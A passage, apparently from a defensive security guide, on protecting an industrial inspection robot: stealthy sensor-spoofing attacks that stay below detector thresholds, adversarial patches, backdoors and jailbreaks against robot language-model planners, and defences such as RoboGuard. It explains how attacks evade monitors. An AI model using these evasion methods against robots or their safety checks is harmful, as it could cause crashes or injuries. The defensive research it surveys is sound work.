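The main objection to residual detection is that it can miss attacks that cause only small errors. The detector has to ignore small residuals because wind, friction and sensor noise cause them even when there is no attack. Quinonez and colleagues point out that a robot would not need sensors if its model could predict its movements perfectly.

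In tests on simulated vehicles, a real drone and a real rover, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, found that such attacks could cause crashes or large detours without an alarm. They extended the work to eight vehicles, three of them real, in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020). One detector used control invariants and the other used residuals from an extended Kalman filter, a common kind of state estimator. The table shows how far the real vehicles strayed without triggering an alarm:

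| Vehicle | Length of route | Deviation with control invariants | Deviation with Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixhawk drone, ArduCopter software | 50 m | 11 m | 8 m |
| Sky-viper drone | 50 m | 15 m | 13 m |
| Aion R1 rover | 36 m | 11.2 m | 9 m |

The error grew with distance, reaching 160 metres on a simulated 5 km flight. Another attack briefly delayed sensor data at intervals, which made the real drones' missions about a third longer and the rover's 65% longer.

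Detectors were weakest when a drone changed what it was doing. On both real drones, predictions could be off by 14 degrees during such changes even without an attack, so the thresholds had to be loose. The team attacked during landing and crashed the 150-gram Sky-viper in four of five missions. They also crashed the Pixhawk, which weighs about 2 kg, in two of five missions with each of two autopilots. The inspection robot may be similarly vulnerable when it stands up, sits down or starts to climb stairs.

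Dash and colleagues assumed more access than a spoofer in a car park would have. They replaced software libraries on the vehicles, which let them adjust the false data as each vehicle moved. But they did not need the vehicle's design, because they could learn how it behaved from recordings of five to seven missions. Preparing a GNSS attack on a self-driving car may not take long either, since Shen and colleagues needed at most half a day to find effective settings for theirs.

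An attacker who controls both the commands and the sensor data may leave no residual. *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (2024) distinguishes this from an ordinary stealthy attack, which causes small changes that stay below the threshold. For example, an attacker could reverse every left and right command to a robot, and also reverse the left and right positions that it reports. The robot would follow a mirror image of its route while the reported positions matched the planner's predictions exactly. A better motion model cannot detect this, but message authentication can make the attack harder, as can a separate sensor whose data the attacker cannot change.

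### Looking for patterns in small residuals

Hidden attacks may leave a pattern even when every residual is small. Normal residuals should fall evenly on both sides of zero and in no particular order, but an attacker who wants to push a robot left has to make them fall more to one side.

*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) combines two tests for patterns in the residuals. The signed-rank test ranks recent residuals by absolute size, starting at 1 for the smallest, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. The two totals should be similar. The runs test counts unbroken stretches of rising or falling residuals. A random sequence of 100 residuals should contain about 66 of these stretches, and a much higher or lower count suggests a pattern.

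The researchers simulated a wheeled robot and set each test to raise false alarms about 5% of the time. They then tried a one-sided attack and one that made the residuals rise three times and fall once, over and over. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm:

| Test | No attack | One-sided attack | Repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank test | 3.9% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
| Runs test | 4.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
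| Limit on single residuals | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Cumulative sum test | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The two size-based tests barely responded to either attack, while each pattern test detected one of them. Both attacks steered a real wheeled robot into a forbidden area without triggering the limit on single residuals, but each attack raised the alarm rate of the matching pattern test.

These tests need time to collect readings. A window of 100 readings took five seconds in the simulation but would take 20 seconds with the inspection robot's GNSS receiver, and the robot could walk 26 metres in that time. With a shorter window, the tests would react sooner but miss subtler attacks.

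*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) presents a detector that does not need to store a window of data. It combines the sensors' residuals into one number and compares that with a reference value, such as the number's median under normal conditions. A counter goes up by one when the number is above the reference value and down by one when it is below, but never drops below zero. If the reference value is the median and the counter triggers an alarm and resets at three, normal data should cause an alarm about once every 12 readings, while an attack that keeps the number above the median causes one every three readings. A second counter detects numbers that are too often below the reference value. The operator responds to a change in the alarm rate rather than to each alarm. Bonczek and Bezzo tested the method only in simulation.

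An adaptive attacker can imitate randomness, but doing so weakens the attack. Bonczek and colleagues calculated that, over a long window, no more than about 29% of the residuals can be as large as the detector allows. The rest must be tiny and in the opposite direction. If the detector has a fixed limit on single residuals, this reduces the average push on the robot's position to about 29% of that limit.

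The cumulative sum test alone does not provide the same protection. With b at 0.5 metres, an attacker could repeat a sequence of three residuals near zero followed by one of 2 metres. S would rise to 1.5 metres and fall back to zero each time, while the average push stayed at about 0.5 metres. A robot therefore needs a limit on single residuals as well as a running total.

### Adapting the threshold to conditions

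A fixed threshold has to allow for the worst normal conditions, so larger attacks can go undetected when conditions are good. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2021) describes a detector that adjusted its thresholds using sensors from other control loops, which helped it distinguish disturbances from attacks. The researchers demonstrated it on the speed control of an electric motor.

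In simulation, sudden gusts caused false alarms in SAVIOR, but adding a wind sensor's measurements to the motion model prevented them. Choi and colleagues' detector had only small errors in winds of up to 25 m/s. Its higher tolerance for error made it less sensitive to wind, but also less able to detect weak attacks.

The inspection robot could use different thresholds for concrete, gravel and stairs, and Choi and colleagues suggest a separate model for each payload. But an attacker might exploit these adjustments. If a false camera image makes the robot classify concrete as gravel, the detector will tolerate larger errors.

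### Limiting the damage

Engineers can also accept that some attacks will stay hidden and calculate how much harm they could do. Under the cumulative sum test, the residuals in n readings can add up to at most T + n × b without an alarm, starting from S = 0. If the estimator corrects its position by a tenth of each residual, as in the earlier example, the largest hidden error after a minute is:

0.1 × (5 + 300 × 0.5) = 15.5 metres

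Halving T reduces this only to 15.25 metres, but halving b reduces it to 8 metres. More accurate predictions therefore help even against an attacker who knows the detector, because they allow a smaller b.

Quinonez and colleagues tested this approach by designing the most harmful hidden attack they could against each detector. They falsified a simulated drone's altitude reading for 20 seconds. The drone crashed without an alarm when it used the linear detector, but with SAVIOR its altitude changed only slightly and recovered after the attack. Dash and colleagues also found that tighter thresholds helped. In a simulator, a rover's own thresholds allowed a deviation of 14 metres on a 50-metre route, while those that Choi and colleagues had used for one rover allowed only 4 metres.

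The two teams still reached different conclusions about detectors based on extended Kalman filters. Erba and Tippenhauer attribute this to different assumptions about the attacker. Quinonez and colleagues excluded attackers who could falsify every sensor and motor signal, while Dash and colleagues allowed coordinated attacks on several sensors.

The owner of the inspection robot can compare the largest hidden error with the layout of the site. If the route passes two metres from the edge of a loading dock, the formula shows that an attacker could push the robot that far in six seconds without an alarm. The LiDAR comparison detected the example attack in three seconds, but if the LiDAR is also unreliable there, moving the route further from the edge is safer.

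## Training perception and control to withstand manipulation

Checking a robot's motion against physics does not help when its sensors work correctly but a learned model misreads their data. For example, a printed patch beside a gauge can make the model misread the gauge without changing the usual difference between the robot's predicted and measured motion. Engineers can retrain the model on manipulated inputs, run it inside a procedure with a mathematical guarantee, or leave it unchanged and check its output. Most of these options need more computing time, reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, or both.

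### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the smallest average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the smallest error after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses this as one search inside another:

minimise over w: the average of [ maximum over allowed d of L(f(x + d), y) ]

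Here w stands for the weights of the model f, x is an image, y is the correct answer, d is the attacker's change and L measures the error. Engineers solve it in a loop:

1. Take a batch of training images, such as photographs of gauges.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search for the change to each image that raises the error most, using gradients as an attacker would.
3. Hold the changed images fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the error on them.
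4. Repeat with the next batch, searching for new changes each time.

Each step of the inner search takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so with ten search steps per batch, a one-day training run takes about 11 days. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found that training time grows in proportion to the number of search steps. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Generalist++* (2025) used three steps instead of ten. Training then takes about four times as long as ordinary training, but the model trains against weaker attacks.

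Adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy on clean images for as long as the model is in use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 1.6% of the brightness range. Normally trained models of the same designs scored 8.5 points higher on clean images.

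Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a normally trained model gets every attacked image wrong. Given these averages, adversarial training would reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than about 15% of all images. If they altered one image in 1,000, adversarial training would reduce total harm only if an error caused by an attack did more than about 180 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That is possible on an industrial site, because an attacker can target the most important gauge.

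On easy tasks, the loss of accuracy can be too small to measure. In the Householder study, models that read handwritten digits scored between 99.4% and 99.5% with or without adversarial training. Visual place recognition, in which a robot finds its position by matching a camera image to stored ones, is harder and closer to the inspection robot's work. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) retrained two models for this task. After three passes through the data, plain adversarial training had lowered their clean accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points, while the study's own method had lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4. When the loss was limited to five points, the models trained with the study's method found the right place for 47.3% and 55.3% of attacked images. Plain adversarial training produced no usable model within that limit.

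Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because the search for the most damaging change during training may not find it. It also prepares a model only for the kind of change that the engineers allowed, so training against faint changes to every pixel does not prepare it for a brightly coloured sticker.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee. Instead of classifying an image once, the robot makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than a certain radius R can alter that answer:

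R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

The noise level s is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value in the image. The number p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and it must be above one half. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula works because an attacker who changes the image shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, a change of size r lowers the winning probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s). The answer is safe as long as this probability stays above 50%, which happens when r is less than R.

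With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. A change of size 0.25 could reduce the winning answer's share from 99% to about 91%, and one of size 0.58 could reduce it to 50%.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. In the earlier gauge example, the attacker changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each. That is a change of size 1.0, which is outside the radius of 0.58. Doubling the noise to s = 0.5 would raise the radius to 1.16, enough to cover the attack, but only if the model still recognised 99% of the noisier copies.

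The guarantee does not cover patches, which change the image far too much. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values. If each one changes by 0.5, the size of the total change is √(7,500 × 0.25) = 43, about 75 times the guaranteed radius. Using more copies hardly helps. Even if 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, p would be about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and R would be 0.95. To raise R to 43, the engineer would need a noise level of about 11 in an image whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, which would completely hide the picture.

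Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 49% of ImageNet images against any change of size below 0.5. An attacker who can make such small changes usually controls the camera's data already, so smoothing protects the inspection robot against an unlikely attack.

### Certified defences made for patches

A patch may change its pixels as much as it likes, but it occupies only one region. If the robot covers that region with a blank mask, the attack disappears. PatchCleanser, a certified defence that works with any image classifier, tries masks in many positions because it does not know where the patch is. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used 36 overlapping masks on images of 128 by 128 pixels. Wherever an attacker puts a patch of up to 20 by 20 pixels, at least one mask hides all of it. The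 defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all 36 answers agree, accept that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, and add every other mask to it in turn.
3. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, accept it.
4. If none does, accept the majority answer.

The guarantee covers any patch-free image that the classifier labels correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, the classifier still labels it correctly under the mask that hides the patch, whether that mask is used alone or with any other. A wrong minority answer therefore cannot pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the majority is wrong, the right answer passes step 3 and wins. The patch's pattern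 does not matter, so the guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the defence.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). Traffic signs proved much harder, until Saxena and colleagues trained the classifier on images with pairs of masks already in place:

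| Training | Clean images, with defence | Certified | Attacked images, no defence | Attacked images, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| On masked images | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

A mask in the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. A smaller model with normal training had an error rate of about 3% when masks were at the border and 50% to 59% when they covered the centre. Gauges would probably have the same problem, because a mask large enough to cover a sticker may also cover the needle.

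The 85.7% in the table comes from digital patches designed to attack the undefended model. A patch designed to attack the defence might do more damage, but it cannot reduce accuracy on those test images below 60% if it is within the size limit.

The limit on patch size is a share of the image, so the physical size it allows depends on distance. Saxena and colleagues certified patches covering 2.4% of the image, or about 16% of its width. If the image shows one metre of wall, that is a 16 cm sticker. When the robot halves its distance, the same sticker fills four times the area and the guarantee no longer holds. The newer *CertMask* (2025) also tested patches of no more than 3%, so neither defence's results extend to an attacker using a poster.

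These methods are too slow for some robot tasks. If each classification takes 10 milliseconds and they run one after another, processing an image takes between 0.36 and 6.7 seconds. A robot standing in front of a gauge can wait that long, but a program that checks ten images a second for people cannot.

A robot that only needs a warning can use certified detection, which raises an alarm instead of solving the harder problem of recovering the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy only 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below clean accuracy on three image datasets, for patches covering about 2% of the image. If the inspection robot raised an alarm at a gauge, a person could go and read it.

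### Training a walking controller against an opponent

A walking controller has no single correct output for each input, so engineers score a whole walk. The robot earns reward for keeping to the commanded speed and loses it for falling. In robust reinforcement learning, a second program disturbs the robot during training, and the two have opposite goals:

maximise over controllers: [ minimum over opponents of the expected reward ]

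*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adversarial training as a zero-sum game, in which an opponent gains whatever the controller loses. To prepare a controller for false sensor readings, engineers first train it to walk in simulation. They then hold it fixed while the opponent learns which small errors in tilt, speed or joint-angle readings make the robot fall. The controller trains again with those errors present, and the two keep alternating.

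The opponent's limits determine what the controller learns. The real ANYmal in Shi and colleagues' tests lost its balance only when tilt errors reached 3°, so the controller would learn little from an opponent limited to 1°. An opponent allowed 20° might topple the robot on every walk, and the controller might learn that standing still earns the most reward. The obstacle-avoidance study weakens its opponent for a similar reason. The opponent moves an obstacle around a four-legged robot and has "bounded rationality", meaning that it favours harmful moves but does not always choose the most harmful one.

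Two other studies focus on making the opponent efficient. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one against controllers for the ANYmal and the Aliengo, another four-legged robot. A learned mask selects which of the robot's observations to disturb. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used a similar opponent on an ANYmal crossing several kinds of terrain, including a field of obstacles. Both studies ran in a physics simulator, so an owner would still need to test a retrained controller on a real robot held up by a safety rope.

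Training without an opponent takes less computation. In *PA-LOCO* (2024), a "teacher" controller learns to walk using data on the outside forces that disturb the robot. A "student" controller then learns to do the same job from body sensors alone. This prepares a robot for pushes and rough ground, but not necessarily for an attacker. The attacker trained by Shi and colleagues toppled a controller that had passed every standard push test.

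*RobustVLA* (2025) tested this kind of training on a real robot arm. It first measured how vision-language-action models performed under 17 kinds of disturbance and found that errors in the movements themselves did the most harm. Models that already resisted disturbed images did no better against other kinds of disturbance. The team then trained a model against the worst-case error in its own movements, while requiring it to respond consistently to harmless variations in its inputs. On the real arm, under four types of disturbance and with only 25 training demonstrations, the model's success rate was 65.6% higher than that of π0. Because the arm was bolted to a table and could not fall over, the result is little evidence of whether this training helps robots keep their balance.

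### Defending vision-language-action models

Most defences for vision-language-action models date from 2025 and 2026, and researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

#### Retraining the image encoder

The image encoder turns a picture into numbers that the rest of the model uses. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* retrained only this part of OpenVLA, keeping a copy of the original encoder as a reference. During training, the researchers kept updating a patch covering 5% of the image to make it more damaging. They trained the new encoder so that its output for each image, with or without the patch, matched the original encoder's output for the clean image. Every 1,000 rounds they restarted the patch from random colours so that the encoder would not adapt to a single pattern.

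Retraining raised OpenVLA's success rate with the patch in view from zero to 34%, but it did not protect the model against a different patch. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed a patch that draws the model's attention from the task to itself, and the retrained model failed 96.6% of its tasks.

Their own defence therefore trains the encoder to keep the model's attention where it would be without a patch. When they redesigned their patch to attack the defended model, the model still succeeded at 71% of tasks. On one group of tasks, leaving out the attention requirement raised the failure rate under attack from 17.0% to 87.5%. The defence adds no delay because the retrained model is the same size as the original. The test on a real arm was easier for the defence, since the team used the same printed patch against the original and retrained models.

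#### Comparing the camera with the joints

A patch can mislead a camera model about where the robot's arm is, but it cannot move the sensors in the joints. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, turned this into a check that needs no retraining:

1. Calculate from the joint angles, the arm's shape and the camera's position where the arm should appear in the image.
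2. Find the regions that the model's image encoder represents as robot.
3. Measure how far these regions lie from the expected place, and raise an alarm if the distance is too large.
4. After an alarm, make the model ignore the regions that contribute most to the mismatch, a few at a time, until it disappears or the method reaches a set limit.

A second kind of sensor is most useful when the attack looks natural. In one test, the attack was a picture of another robot arm added to the scene. Given one clean and one attacked image, the check that used the second sensor scored the attacked one higher about 97% of the time with OpenVLA, compared with 78% for the best method that used the camera alone.

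They also tried patches designed to evade the check. The better a patch evaded detection, the less it disrupted the robot, until it did no more harm than random noise. This test covered one model and one group of tasks. The check also misses patches that change how the model recognises an object but not how it sees the arm.

The inspection robot's gauge camera rarely shows the robot's body, so the robot would need a different comparison. It can slow down if the LiDAR detects a person-sized object where the camera model finds empty ground, although a stack of boxes would also trigger this rule. LiDAR cannot read a dial, so to check a gauge reading, the robot could photograph the gauge from two angles or compare the reading with the plant's own pressure sensor.

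#### Suppressing or masking the patch

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, looked inside the model for a pattern of activity that appears when a patch is in view. Their defence weakens that pattern only when a small detector signals a patch. Weakening it all the time cut one model's success rate on tasks without an attack from 54% to 35%, so the pattern must also matter for normal tasks. The gains were small. For SmolVLA, a compact model, success under attack rose from 6.2% to 7.6% over 500 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

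In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) extended the masking method to movements. Two masked images rarely produce exactly the same movement, so the team first measured how much masking changes the movement when there is no attack. The robot then carries out a movement as certified only if it stays within that normal range whichever second mask is applied. Otherwise, the robot uses the most consistent movement it found, without a certificate.

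In simulation, four models completed between 84% and 94% of their tasks under patch attacks, and between 62% and 94% with every movement certified. A real robot arm succeeded in nine of ten runs without a patch, four with a patch, and six with both the patch and the defence. A gain of two runs in ten is weak evidence that the defence helps, and only three of the six successes had a full certificate.

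The certificate means that the movement is close to one the model would have made with the patch hidden, but that movement may still be wrong. The method is also slow. With a grid of 64 masks, one of the settings in the study, certifying a movement takes at least 65 runs of the model, or 6.5 seconds if each run takes 100 milliseconds and they run one after another.

The table shows the share of tasks that robots completed. The patches and tasks differ between rows, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

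| Defence | Model and setting | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense* | OpenVLA, simulation | 75% | 73% | 0% | 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulation | 77% | 77% | 0% | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenVLA, real arm | 72% | Not reported | 23% | 65% |
| Wang, Li and Xu | OpenVLA, simulation, average of seven patches | 68% | 68% | 1% | 63% |
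| Wang, Li and Xu | π0, simulation, most harmful patch | 92% | 92% | 21% | 89% |
| Wang, Li and Xu | OpenVLA, real arm | 95% | Not reported | 25% | 80% |
| Horiba and colleagues | π0.5, simulation | 54% | 55% | 26% | 32% |
| Horiba and colleagues | SmolVLA, simulation | 41% | 37% | 6% | 8% |
| Lu and colleagues | π0.5, real arm | 90% | Not reported | 40% | 60% |

#### Backdoors

Training against adversarial patches does not remove a backdoor, because the harmful behaviour is already in the weights. In *AttackVLA*, asking a separate language model to spot suspicious instructions helped only partly, and backdoor attacks still succeeded 54.67% of the time on average.

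*TrustVLA* (2026) reports much better results from monitoring the model while it runs, locating the trigger and restoring normal behaviour. The method cut the success rate of one backdoor attack from almost 100% to between 0.6% and 9.5% across four groups of simulated tasks. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670. At that rate, a robot that carries out 20 tasks a day would have a false alarm about once a month.

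### Checking plans against written safety rules

Some robots use a language model to write a plan, which other programs then carry out. A check outside that model can reject a dangerous plan whether it came from a jailbreak, a backdoor or an honest mistake. PROTEA uses a second language model as the judge. RoboGuard, from Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, leaves the final decision to formal logic:

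1. Before the robot starts work, its owner writes general rules, such as "do not harm people" and "avoid hazardous areas".
2. As the robot moves, it keeps a map of places and objects and the connections between them.
3. A separate language model applies the rules to the current map and writes the resulting restrictions in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never" and "not until". If there is a person in region 2, it might produce "never go to region 2". It never receives the user's messages, so nobody can jailbreak it by talking to the robot.
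4. A program translates the proposed plan into the same notation.
5. The program goes through the plan step by step. If the plan meets every restriction, the robot carries it out. If not, the program replaces it with one that does.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto somebody. In simulation, an automated jailbreak made the unprotected planner produce a harmful plan 92.3% of the time. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see its map and its restrictions. It allowed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped every attack in a test of 35 harmful requests.

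Step 5 comes with a proof that the final plan obeys the restrictions, but step 3 has no such proof. The failures came from missing restrictions, for example when the language model did not recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In one set of tests, the share of successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model was not made to reason step by step.

Like PROTEA, RoboGuard depends on an accurate description of the surroundings, so a patch that hides a person can defeat it. In one test on the real robot, RoboGuard restricted the route only after the robot had found a person and added them to the map.

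A plan can also pass the check and go wrong later. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that RoboGuard filters plans before execution but does not control the robot while it carries them out. *RoboSafe* (2025) checks each action just before the robot performs it, taking recent actions into account, and blocks the action or asks for a new plan if it finds a danger.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes two simpler checks that suit the inspection robot. Fixed rules can reject individual actions, and reachability analysis can reject any plan that could take the robot outside a safe area. If the robot walks at 1.3 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², it travels 0.26 metres before braking and another 0.42 metres before stopping, so a filter should reject any command to walk towards a ledge less than 0.7 metres away. A false satellite signal that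 shifts the robot's estimated position by two metres would defeat this filter, unless the filter uses a direct measurement of the distance to the edge.

Safety rules do not verify who is giving orders. An intruder with a stolen password could send a robot along a safe route to photograph a control room. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking" and adds a separate check that someone has authorised the mission. It also measures useful work separately from safety, since a robot that refuses every order would otherwise look secure.

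### Which threats each measure covers

| Measure | Threats to the inspection robot that it reduces | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with patches | Printed patch | Patches unlike those in training |
| Randomised smoothing | None of the six in the threat table | Patches; it covers only faint changes to the whole image |
| Certified patch defence | Printed patch | Patches above the size limit |
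| Training against an opponent | Device at the dock, if it only causes small errors in tilt or speed; also sound attacks on the IMU | A forged but normal-looking command to walk off a ledge |
| Agreement between sensors | Printed patch, spoofed satellite signal | Attacks on both sensors at once |
| Written rules for plans | Stolen cloud password, tampered update that changes only the planner | Forged velocity commands, which bypass the planner; safe but unauthorised missions |

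A fixed-rule filter between the velocity topic and the walking controller reduces the threat from forged velocity commands. It should run on a separate computer, because an intruder who controls the main one could switch the filter off.

Three of these measures mainly address the printed patch, which has the lowest score in the threat table (0.06). If the robot relied on a camera model to avoid people, the patch's impact would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and its score to 0.08, still the lowest in the table. The owner should therefore secure the cloud account and authenticate the robot's messages before paying for a retrained model. This order of priorities could change for a robot steered directly by a vision-language-action model, because a sticker could then affect every movement.

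## What the robot should do after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot or its operator responds in time. Stopping, the obvious response, endangers some robots and may be what an attacker wants.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A wheeled robot can brake and stand still. Sabouri rates recovery from a failure as "trivial" for wheeled robots, "complex" for four-legged robots and "impossible" for drones, which will probably crash if they fail in the air.

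Many drones land automatically when something goes wrong. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can be a mistake after an attack, because the drone may come down in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands. Iran claims to have used a cyberattack to make an American RQ-170 surveillance drone land on its territory. That incident inspired one of the examples in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025).

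A sudden halt on stairs or in mid-step may topple the inspection robot. It should therefore finish the step, stand, sit down and only then cut motor power. If an intruder has altered the balance software, cutting power at once may be less dangerous.

Anyone who can set off alarms at will can keep the robot from working. If it stopped whenever GNSS and LiDAR disagreed, someone with a transmitter in the car park could end every patrol without steering the robot, and a leaking valve might go unnoticed.

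### Matching the response to the alarm

The inspection robot's owner could choose between six responses:

| Response | When it suits the inspection robot | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | One weak alarm, or a network scan, while the robot is far from people and ledges | A real attack continues |
| Slow down | An uncertain alarm near people or a ledge | An attacker can delay patrols |
| Ignore one sensor | GNSS disagrees with both the LiDAR and the leg joints | The robot drops the wrong sensor |
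| Switch controller | The main controller's commands differ sharply from a trusted backup's | The backup relies on the same false data |
| Stop, then sit | An unknown program publishes velocity commands, or the robot no longer knows where it is | An attacker can halt patrols |
| Isolate from the network | An intruder controls a program or holds a valid password | The operator loses the video and the remote stop |

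The stronger the evidence of an attack, the more drastic the robot's response should be. Suppose one window in 1,000 belongs to an attack, and a detector flags 90% of attack windows and 1% of normal ones. After one alarm, the probability of an attack is about 8%, which might justify slowing down but not abandoning the patrol. If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the probability rises to 89%.

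*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents LASE-AD, a method that builds this kind of reasoning into the controller by treating alarms as uncertain evidence and using active learning to gather more. It has been tested only on a simulated cart balancing a pole, where it outperformed existing robust estimators, especially during long attacks on several sensors. Tests on drones and ground vehicles are still to come.

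### How much space the robot needs

A response has to take effect before the robot reaches the hazard. The distance it travels after an attack begins is:

distance = speed × (detection delay + decision time) + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

The table assumes that the inspection robot walks at 1 m/s towards the edge of a loading dock two metres away and brakes at 2 m/s², so braking takes 0.25 metres. It also assumes that the decision takes 0.2 seconds, except in the first row, which uses a reaction time measured on a wheeled robot with RIPS, an intrusion prevention system for ROS 2. The other delays come from the earlier detector examples and tests.

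| Detector | Detection and decision | Total distance | Stops in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPS rule against unauthorised navigation | 0.83 s | 1.08 m | Yes |
| Cumulative sum test, large GNSS error | 1.0 s | 1.25 m | Yes |
| GNSS compared with LiDAR, smaller error | 3.2 s | 3.45 m | No |
| XGBoost, flood of connection requests | 13.28 s | 13.53 m | No |

If an operator has to approve the stop and takes five seconds, the robot fails in every row of the table, so it has to stop before consulting the operator.

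Slowing down shortens both the distance covered during the delay and the braking distance. At 0.5 m/s, a robot using the GNSS and LiDAR comparison would stop after 1.66 metres, which is inside the limit. At 0.25 m/s, it has almost eight seconds before it must start braking, which may be enough for the operator to look at the video. A low speed limit near ledges protects the robot even before the first alarm. The robot should find the ledges with its LiDAR, since a spoofer could defeat a limit based on GNSS.

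### Handing over to a backup controller

A controller can turn a small false reading into a large movement. In a test on a real drone, false GNSS data caused a position error of no more than 0.2 metres, but the controller responded by tilting the drone up to 20 degrees sideways. It was a PID controller, a standard type that keeps correcting the gap between the measured and intended positions. Such a controller copes well with random noise, which soon averages out, but an attacker can keep pushing the readings in one direction.

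To limit this reaction, *PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to predict the commands the PID controller would give without an attack, leaving out inputs that tend to magnify one another's errors. The two controllers run side by side. If their outputs differ by more than a threshold, the vehicle follows the neural network until the attack ends.

Under attacks on the GNSS receiver and gyroscope, PID-Piper completed 25 of 30 simulated missions (83%) with no crashes. An earlier method, which replaced the sensors with software estimates, completed four and crashed or stalled in 11. On two real drones and a rover, PID-Piper succeeded about 87% of the time and increased the processing load by 6.35% on average. Most of its failures came from attacks near the end of a mission, when the network had too little time to correct the vehicle's course.

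Dash and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero, but they counted a false alarm only if it made the mission fail. PID-Piper's backup controller took over in three of 30 attack-free missions. Missions lasted about three minutes, so this happened roughly once every half hour of flight. Needless takeovers at this rate are acceptable only if the backup controls the robot about as well as the original controller, and nobody has shown this for PID-Piper on a walking robot.

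### Removing only the false sensor

Another approach keeps the normal sensors except for those under attack. The 2024 diagnosis-guided method, DeLorean, works in four steps, which the inspection robot could follow if its GNSS receiver reported false positions:

1. **Find the false sensor.** After an alarm, DeLorean checks how much each measured quantity has changed over the last four time steps. If the changes repeatedly exceed a limit learned from normal missions, it blames the sensor that supplies that quantity. The limit is the median change plus three standard deviations.
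2. **Discard recent data.** The robot saves its history in windows of, say, 15 seconds. If the alarm comes 40 seconds into the patrol, it discards the window that began at 30 seconds and keeps the one before.
3. **Rebuild the state.** Starting from its position at 30 seconds, the robot uses a motion model and its own commands to calculate where it should be now. If it has walked for 10 seconds at 1 m/s and the model's speed is 3% wrong, the new position is wrong by 30 cm.
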